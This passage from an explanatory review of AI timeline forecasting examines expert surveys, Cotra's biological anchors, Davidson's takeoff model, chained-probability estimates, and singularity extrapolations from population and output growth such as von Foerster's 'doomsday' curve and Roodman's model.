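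A better sample would not solve these problems. Grace defends the survey's methods in *FAQ*. Her team paid respondents, kept the topic in the invitation vague, and tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. About 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, which is roughly normal for a survey of this kind. These precautions make the answers more likely to represent the field, and thousands of respondents make the average precise. But a precise average for one wording does not show which wording captures what researchers really believe, or whether they have a settled belief at all. Grace recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

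A forecaster who uses such a survey makes a subjective choice about which wording to rely on, and comparing the answers to different wordings shows how much that choice affects the forecast. In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median date by 69 years, and asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities moved it by 17.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

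The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of people repeatedly to track how their views change. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments).

In the spring 2026 round, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, on the condition that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Both gave that condition an 80% chance. The round's main definition of AGI compares machines with 90th-percentile professionals of 2025, but a footnote to the announcement gives a stricter one, which requires the system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

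Without the condition, the dates would be later. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The median expert gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those estimates reaches 62.5% in roughly 2057.

The experts' 2050 is later than the 2047 from the 2023 survey, which is surprising. The panel's milestone should be easier to reach, since it leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, and the panel answered after more than two further years of rapid progress. But the panel includes different people, and its date is for when a majority agrees that AGI exists, which could be years after the first system qualifies. A member who expected AGI in 2040 and then five years of argument about it should have answered 2045.

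In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts on the panel's early questions came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so about half would remain even if the experts agreed with each other. Expertise also doesn't guarantee accuracy. By late 2025, AI had already exceeded most members' near-term expectations on a difficult coding test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

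### The dispute over the three scenarios

One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would then say each scenario best matched what had happened. The institute originally reported the answers as probabilities, saying the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

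The critic Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected first to the survey's scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI handled about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots unloaded dishwashers. No scenario had progress nearly stopping. Bouchard argued that this set of scenarios could anchor people on fast progress as the normal case.

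One of the report's co-authors replied that respondents were asked for the "best matching" scenario, so they could choose the slow one if they expected anything slower, and that other questions in the survey cover a wider range of outcomes. The co-author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some panel members thought that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Bouchard answered that asking for the best match does not prevent anchoring, even among sophisticated respondents.

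The slow scenario no longer looks ambitious for software. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, programming tasks that take an expert about three hours. But even if the scenario turned out to be accurate, reading it could still have anchored people's answers. Giving some members a different set of scenarios would test for this, as Grace and colleagues do with their alternative wordings. The co-author said the institute was testing such effects.

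Bouchard's other objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning the election. The pseudonymous writer titotal worked out the consequences for the panel in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

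0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This is the best answer if the scoring penalises the square of the error, as the panel's did. If it penalised the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Both answers differ from the expert's own estimate of 23%. Few people would do this calculation during a survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Nobody can now tell how many members gave their own probability of rapid progress and how many predicted the vote.

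The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended asking about the panel's future opinion, arguing that they can check the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the problem affected one question out of 18, but considered that question key because few of the others dealt with AI progress in general. titotal recommended asking panel members for their own probabilities and adding a separate question that the institute can score.

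For the 2026 question about AGI, members estimate the chance that a majority will agree, which avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. But their answers still depend on what they expect from one another as well as from AI. Two members who expect AI to develop in the same way could give different dates if only one of them trusts the panel's judgement.

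## What happens when many separate guesses are combined into one date?

A survey respondent can give a date without explaining it, whereas a modeller breaks the question into parts, such as how much computing AGI needs and how quickly computing gets cheaper. The modeller estimates each part and calculates a date from the estimates, so readers can see which ones affect the date most. The modeller also has to choose a rule for combining the estimates, and that choice can change the date more than any single estimate.

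### The Uncertain Future

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes The Uncertain Future, a web tool that let people build their own forecast of human-level AI. For each input, users drew a curve showing how likely they thought each value was. The inputs included how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would last, how much computing it would take to model a brain, and the risk of nuclear war or another major disruption.

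The tool combined these curves using a Bayes net, which maps which quantities affect which others and has a probability rule for each connection. The effect is much like running a Monte Carlo simulation on the curves, and the user gets a probability for each date.

Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to replace the single storylines that futurists usually told. People tend to be overconfident in a specific story they can easily picture, and to neglect the many other possibilities. Suppose a user gives a 70% chance that Moore's law lasts as long as they expect, a 60% chance that their range for the brain is right, and an 85% chance of no major disruption. If these are independent, the chance of all three is only 36%. Many users of the tool found that their main scenario had less than half of their total probability.

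Users chose all the numbers themselves, though the tool displayed experts' estimates that they could copy for subjects they knew little about, such as nuclear war. Two users who disagreed about the date could compare their curves to find which input caused the disagreement. But the designers had fixed the map, so users could not add a route to AI that it left out.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used a more detailed model to forecast transformative AI in her 2020 draft report on biological anchors. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

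The report estimates how much computing it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. Nobody knew how much was needed, so Cotra estimated it from comparisons with nature, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives each anchor's central estimate, in arithmetic operations, and the weight she assigned to that anchor.

| Anchor | What training would require | Operations | Weight |
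|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a human brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like model that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with the brain's processing power and as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
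| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs to show whether a change has improved its performance. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one learning to manage a long project. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

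Judgement affects the estimates as well as the weights. The brain figures alone gave about 10^27 operations for the lifetime anchor, but Cotra raised this to 10^28, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any one time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

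To work out when developers could afford each amount, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then a weighted average:

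chance by that year = sum of (weight of each anchor × chance that its requirement is affordable by then)

The result was 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her model could not give a probability above 90%, because the last row of the table contributes nothing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to the anchors themselves. As *The bio anchors forecast* summarizes his argument, evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the computation one needs is a poor guide to the computation the other needs. *The bio anchors forecast* replies that the two searches have related aims, since developers judge AI by human abilities. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the evolution anchor could serve as an upper limit, because simulating evolution in enough detail would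 eventually produce intelligence. But that limit is too high to help much in estimating a date.

### Why a thousandfold error can cost only a few years

The anchors differ by 13 powers of ten, which seems to make a forecast hopeless. The dates are much closer together because effective compute, the computing used in training scaled up to count better algorithms, grows by multiplication. If it grows by a factor g each year, then

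years to wait = log(requirement / current effective compute) / log(g)

An error in the requirement therefore shifts the date by a fixed number of years, and faster growth makes the shift smaller. Under Cotra's trends after 2025, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the same increase takes 2.9 years.

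The table applies the formula to the medium-horizon anchor and to requirements a thousand times lower and higher. It starts from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and assumes constant growth.

| Annual growth in effective compute | 3 × 10^31 operations | 3 × 10^34 operations | 3 × 10^37 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2040 | 2048 | 2055 |
| 3.6 times | 2034 | 2040 | 2045 |
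| 10.7 times | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |

With the requirement fixed at 3 × 10^34, changing the growth rate from 2.5 to 10.7 moves the date by 17 years. Making the requirement a thousand times larger moves the date by at most seven years. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study growth rates before refining the estimate of the brain.

The higher rates come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast. It reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. She was close on spending and the price of computing. Her largest error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she expected.

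Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, which implied a halving every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she thought progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow test that researchers could optimise for directly. With 16 months, the simple calculation above would give 2042 instead of 2048 for the medium-horizon anchor. Later research found faster progress on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains, so even 16 months would have been too long.

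The anchors mattered less. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the human-brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Many changes in the weights therefore have little effect on the median, but a middle value may deserve less trust if it is in the middle only because of which extremes the modeller included.

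The model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for using fixed rates of progress instead of ranges. Using ranges would have widened the forecast and might have shown how much it depended on algorithms. The new data confirm only that effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected. They do not show how much effective compute transformative AI needs, so the table's date of 2031 still depends on the anchor.

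The formula also fails if growth slows. Once spending reached Cotra's cap, cheaper computing and better algorithms alone would take about 12 years to make up a thousandfold shortfall. Errors in the estimated requirement therefore shift the date more in forecasts that extend beyond the boom in spending.

### Cotra's revision

By 2022, Cotra's median date for transformative AI had moved from 2050 to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

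Her most important change was to the goal, which had been an AI that could do almost all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most research and engineering in machine learning, because the resulting systems could speed up the rest. If ten years of work remained and AI made the field ten times faster, the work would take one year. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the shorter horizons more plausible. She made a smaller correction because a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed. That difference equals about two and a half years of growth at a factor of 2.5 a year.

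A reader of the *Two year update* noticed that its probabilities implied a 3.75% chance per year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1% per year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the numbers might shift with more thought, but that some decline made sense because developers could not keep increasing their spending so quickly for decades, and progress would slow when they stopped. The reader agreed that progress would slow, but said that Cotra would have to be very sure the slowdown would begin around 2040 to justify such a sharp drop. If the date of the slowdown is uncertain, the annual chance should fall gradually.

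Cotra has since forecast even earlier dates. In January 2026, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of that year. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Cotra's 2020 model treats AI progress as a set of trends that AI does not affect. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model adds two ways AI could speed them up. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and that AI can also do some of the research. Davidson represents the change in investment as a "wake-up" point, after which spending rises much faster.

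The model takes as an input the effective compute required for full automation, which Davidson set at 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. It also takes the gap in effective compute between AI that can do some tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson judged that effective compute would have to increase 100-fold for AI to go from doing 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000-fold to reach 100%. As AI crosses this gap, it does more of the research, so effective compute grows faster.

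In the model's standard settings, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If effort grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about three. AI that does research counts as additional effort.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* reran the model with newer information. Among other changes, it raised the yearly growth in effective compute from a factor of 2.5 to about 12, based on Epoch AI's data.

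The other change was a judgement that AI systems from late 2024, which had an effective compute of about 10^27 operations, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. If so, full automation would need only about 2 × 10^32 operations, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
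| 2.5% of research tasks already automated | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement saves eight years at the old growth rate but only about six at the new one. The formula describes this effect, but growth in Davidson's model is not constant, so the numbers differ from those in a simple calculation.

*Takeoff speeds update* calls the growth figures uncontroversial and the 2.5% debatable. The 2.5% is based on tests of research engineering and interviews with researchers, which do not directly measure the share of tasks that AI can automate. The analysis also includes three scenarios. In the fastest, AI can already automate 10% of research tasks and full automation comes in 2026. In the slowest, AI can automate 1%, the gap is 100 times wider, progress slows sharply and full automation comes in 2035. The average was 2030.

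AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts by extrapolating coding ability, reports that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated data, and that Epoch AI's GATE, which also includes the automation of AI research, gives 2034 with its median inputs. These dates are close, but they only weakly confirm one another because both models estimate the training requirement in the same way as biological anchors, and an error in that method would make both dates wrong.

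### Multiplying ten probabilities

Cotra averaged her anchors because they were competing answers to one question. Other models list things that must all happen. Epoch AI reviewed one such model, of whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of an entire human brain. In this model, emulation requires enough computing, a funded project, detailed enough brain scans and enough neuroscience to interpret them, so it arrives when the last of the four does. If each had an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the chance of having all four would be about 6%.

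Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this reasoning to ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and large-scale use, so they required robots and enough chips as well as capable software.

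| Step by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
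| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest probability, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. But they were very unsure how much computing AGI needs, and gave an 80% chance that it was within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. AGI could still be cheap enough if its software were much more efficient than the brain.

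If each of n steps has a chance p of being completed, the chance of completing them all is p^n. When there are many steps, a small change in p has a very large effect on the result.

| Chance of each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Multiplying the ten estimates gives the same result as ten steps at about 58% each. To reach the judges' range of 10% to 45%, each step would need a probability of about 79% to 92%. Few people can reliably tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance for an event 20 years away, but using 80% instead of 60% for all ten steps makes the final answer almost 18 times larger. Moderate uncertainty about each step also makes it nearly certain that the whole chain will fail. Sanders defended this in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, arguing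 that the product is small because of the uncertainty about each part.

### Alternative routes and dependent steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They said their method would be unfair if they ignored alternative routes or failed to adjust each probability for success at the earlier steps, and critics accused them of both errors.

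One commenter in the forum discussion said the argument required more things to happen together than necessary. Better algorithms could make up for expensive hardware, for example. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent, normally distributed numbers is above its average by requiring all five to be above theirs. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2, because a high number can make up for a low one.

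The comparison is only partly fair. The 16% estimate already allows for better software to offset weaker hardware, as the commenter later conceded. But the commenter still did not see why the chances for algorithms and learning should be separate factors. AI might also automate research first and then solve the problems of learning and robotics. Sanders accepted this as one possible route.

Sanders and the commenter disagreed more about how fast AI could learn. The commenter argued that thousands of copies of an AI could practise in parallel and finish learning within a year or two. Sanders replied that this works for board games, which a computer can simulate perfectly, but that self-driving cars had needed years of expensive driving on real roads. Sanders was open to raising the 40%.

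Multiplying the chances of separate steps can give too low a figure when the steps depend on a common factor. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be generally easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or generally hard, in which case each has a 30% chance. Each step on its own then has a 60% chance, and multiplying the ten chances gives 0.6%. But the true chance of completing all ten is half of 0.9^10 plus half of 0.3^10, or about 17%. Each success is evidence that progress is easy, so the chance of success rises from 60% at the first step to 75% at the second and 84% at the third if the earlier steps succeed, and eventually to almost 90%.

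Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their estimates already include such adjustments. For example, they gave chips and power 46%, which they considered much higher than the chance without AGI, because a world close to AGI would build factories faster. Some adjustments went the other way, because they thought AGI would make war and regulation more likely. This answer is valid in principle, but readers cannot check whether an intuitive estimate was adjusted enough, and people may find it hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened.

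The last five steps are the clearest case. Another commenter pointed out that if the first five steps are as unlikely as the essay estimates, then in a future where they all happen by 2043, they will probably happen just before then. That would leave little time for anything to derail progress afterwards, so the chance of derailment should be far below the 62% that these steps imply. The reply was that derailments happen earlier and prevent the technology from arriving. That explains why they matter, but it does not justify counting them again after assuming that companies have built the robots and chips. But removing all five steps raises the result only from 0.4% to 1.1%, so somebody who expects AGI by 2043 has to reject the estimates for the technical steps or the claim that all of them are necessary.

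## Can a date for the singularity be read off long-run growth?

The models in the previous section need an estimate of how much computing human-level AI requires. A forecaster can avoid that question by extrapolating the growth of world population and output instead. Over the past few thousand years, both have tended to grow faster as they became larger. If that pattern continued without limit, they would reach a singularity in the mathematical sense, becoming infinite on a date the forecaster can calculate.

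### How growth becomes infinite by a fixed date

Suppose the growth rate g depends on size y in this way:

g = c × y^b

Here c is a constant, and the exponent b measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If b is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. If b is 0.5, doubling the size raises the growth rate by 41%.

Under this rule, 1/g falls by b every year. For an economy growing at 3% a year, 1/g is about 33. If b is 1, that number falls by one each year and reaches zero after 33 years, when the growth rate is infinite. If b is 0.5, it falls half as fast and takes 67 years. In general,

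years left = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

| Exponent b | Growth now 2% | Growth now 3% | Growth now 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 33 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 100 years | 67 years | 50 years |
| 0.25 | 200 years | 133 years | 100 years |
| 0 | Never | Never | Never |

Small changes in the exponent b can therefore move the date by decades. At 3% growth, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 delays the singularity by 17 years, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 delays it by 67 years.

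Errors in b matter most when b is small, because the formula divides by b. If b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and growth is 3%, the median wait is 67 years, but the wait has a 10% chance of exceeding 333 years and its average is infinite. Li, Gao and colleagues prove a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) for a model in which AI speeds up AI research. In their model, a singularity is certain for every positive exponent, but the average wait is infinite if the exponent could be arbitrarily close to zero.

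### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The best-known date of this kind comes from three members of an electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans might be an exception because they can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. Their best fit was

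population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

which corresponds to b of about 1.01. The population doubles each time about half of the remaining years pass. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average, and the curve became infinite in 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.

That decimal falls in mid-November, but the margin of error makes the exact day meaningless. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on the population continuing to grow as it had for the previous two millennia.

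Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was fairly robust. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same equation and the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But when they extended the formula backwards, it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The curve did well for three decades after publication. The table compares it with United Nations (UN) estimates of the actual population.

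| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Annual growth the curve requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% |

The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. But growth had been slowing since 1968, when it peaked at 2.1% a year, and it has since halved, as David Roodman of Open Philanthropy reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The curve required only 1.7% in 1968, so the population moved ahead of it, which hid the slowdown for years. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen that growth was too slow by 1980, when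 the curve required a rate equal to the 1968 peak.

Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children, which the formula did not allow for. Its inventors had thought of this possibility, and they ended their paper by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way of controlling births that would keep the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the singularity and thought that a limit of this kind would prevent it. In practice, birth rates fell in most countries without any worldwide control.

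On 13 November 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and many governments were worried about too few births. Annual births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2025, according to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which also cites a UN projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped following the curve, but growth in economic output slowed much less because output per person kept rising. Roodman therefore fitted a similar curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought output measured the capacity to innovate better than population did. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

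He also added chance to the model to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky discoveries. Their effects build up because a larger economy grows faster, so early good luck speeds up later growth. In 20 simulated histories that started in 10,000 BCE, one economy became infinite by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. In the full calculation, the median date for becoming infinite was 1527 CE.

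Starting the model from actual output in 2019 gives a more precise estimate. The median date becomes 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either side. In the model, output almost certainly becomes infinite eventually. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, kept the 2047 median and contrasted it with a conventional forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

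The 95% range shows how precisely the data fix the median, but not how far chance could move the actual date from it. The range also assumes that the model has the right form. Roodman tested this assumption by fitting the model to the data before a given year and checking where the next figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. Those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than the model predicts. The four figures since 1990 were all unusually low relative to the simulations.

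Recent slow growth greatly affects the date. With the fitted exponent of about 0.55, the simple formula puts a singularity 28 years after 2019 only if growth in 2019 was about 6.5% a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the same formula gives a wait of 50 years, until about 2069, which is later than the whole 95% range for the median. The 2047 date thus depends on growth soon returning to a trend it has been below for decades.

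### Early figures that are mostly guesses

The first figure in the series, for world output in 10,000 BCE, is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person, a standard estimate of the income needed to survive. Until about 1800 most people lived close to that level, so the early output figures are mainly population estimates multiplied by a roughly constant income. The historians McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures are widely used, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally guessed.

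Ben Garfinkel examined these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found most of them extremely unreliable. For example, a well-known 1993 analysis of population history by the economist Michael Kremer supported the idea that growth had accelerated. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

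A modest error in one population estimate can reverse the apparent trend in growth. McEvedy and Jones put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rises from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% larger, growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.034%.

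Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this was part of a much older trend. It could have been a single jump from one steady rate to another. A commenter accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to use but still thought continuous acceleration more likely. The commenter argued that explaining history as a series of periods of steady growth requires a separate rate for each period and a date for each jump, and that such a flexible model can fit almost anything. Growth also kept accelerating for centuries after 1500, when the data are better, which a single jump does not describe well.

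Poor early data are a bigger problem for dating the singularity than for the claim that growth accelerates. Any exponent b above zero eventually produces a singularity, so a forecaster could be fairly confident of acceleration without knowing b precisely. But estimating the date requires a precise value of b, which depends partly on the ancient figures.

Treating history as a series of jumps in the growth rate doesn't rule out a dramatic change either. In 2000 Robin Hanson modelled history as a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last, and concluded that another jump within a century was quite likely. He had only two or three earlier jumps to work from, so the timing is very uncertain.

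### Why output would not become infinite

Roodman treats the model's projection of infinite output in 2047 not as a forecast but as a sign that the model stops working once the world changes enough for something it leaves out to become important.

One omission from the equations is the time new ideas take to spread. They assume that every idea is adopted everywhere immediately. Roodman illustrates the difference with an economy that grows one generation at a time. Its inputs are workers, capital, skills and technology. Each starts at 1 unit, as does output. Every generation, each input grows by the previous generation's output. Doubling workers, capital and skills together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is the square of the input level.

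| Generation | Each input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 |

Growth becomes extremely fast, but output is finite after any number of generations. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay before improvements take effect, however short, removes the singularity from their model too. Growth can still be far faster than exponential, so this objection doesn't rule out a huge acceleration.

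The model also omits natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of them that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He does not treat this as a forecast either, because people might change their behaviour or switch to cleaner energy.

The conditions behind past acceleration may also have gone. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. As countries became richer, families had fewer children, which broke this loop. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the fall in family size can explain why growth accelerated for 10,000 years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the past 150. It would also explain why the population curve failed first. If AI could do the work of researchers, more output could again produce more ideas, so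 Davidson's explanation allows for a new acceleration but does not imply a date for it.

Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. He concludes from the model that the world economy may be less stable than a long run of 3% growth suggests. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* converts the model's projections into dates for transformative AI, but its author advises against using them as forecasts, because models like Cotra's use more relevant information. The author still finds Roodman's work useful for answering people who dismiss transformative AI as out of line with history. This use is reasonable because it requires only that growth has accelerated before.

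### Charts of accelerating milestones

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used a different kind of record to argue that change is accelerating. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he charted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, plotting the time until the next milestone against how long ago each one happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps that shrink from hundreds of millions of years between the earliest milestones to a few years or decades between the latest.

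A line like this can imply a singularity. If each gap between milestones is half the time left before some final date, infinitely many milestones occur by that date. Von Foerster's population doublings follow almost the same rule.

But the horizontal axis of Kurzweil's chart measures time back from today, so the chart always ends at the present. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, pointed out in 2006 that somebody drawing such a chart in an earlier century would have found milestones becoming more frequent towards their own time. Kurzweil based his forecast of a singularity in 2045 on trends in computing, not on this chart. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

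In 2002, before Kurzweil's book appeared, Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts trends, published an analysis of similar data: 13 lists of milestones from various scientific sources. He had no direct measure of how much the world changed at each milestone, so he assumed that all of them were equally important and inferred the speed of change from the gaps between them. He criticised such charts because the curve depends on which milestones are chosen. For example, the telephone, radio and television look like a burst of change if they are listed separately instead of as one event, "electrical communication".

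People also remember recent events in more detail. Suppose one event happens every year for 10,000 years, and all the events are equally important. A historian lists ten from the first 9,000 years, ten from the next 900 and ten from the last 100. The average gap on the list shrinks from 900 years to 90 and then to 10. On Kurzweil's axes the points would fall near a straight line, even though the true rate of change was constant.

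Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists together, including those from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed on which events mattered and when some of them happened, but the combined points showed the same acceleration. This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil chose events to suit his argument, since most of the compilers had no interest in a singularity.

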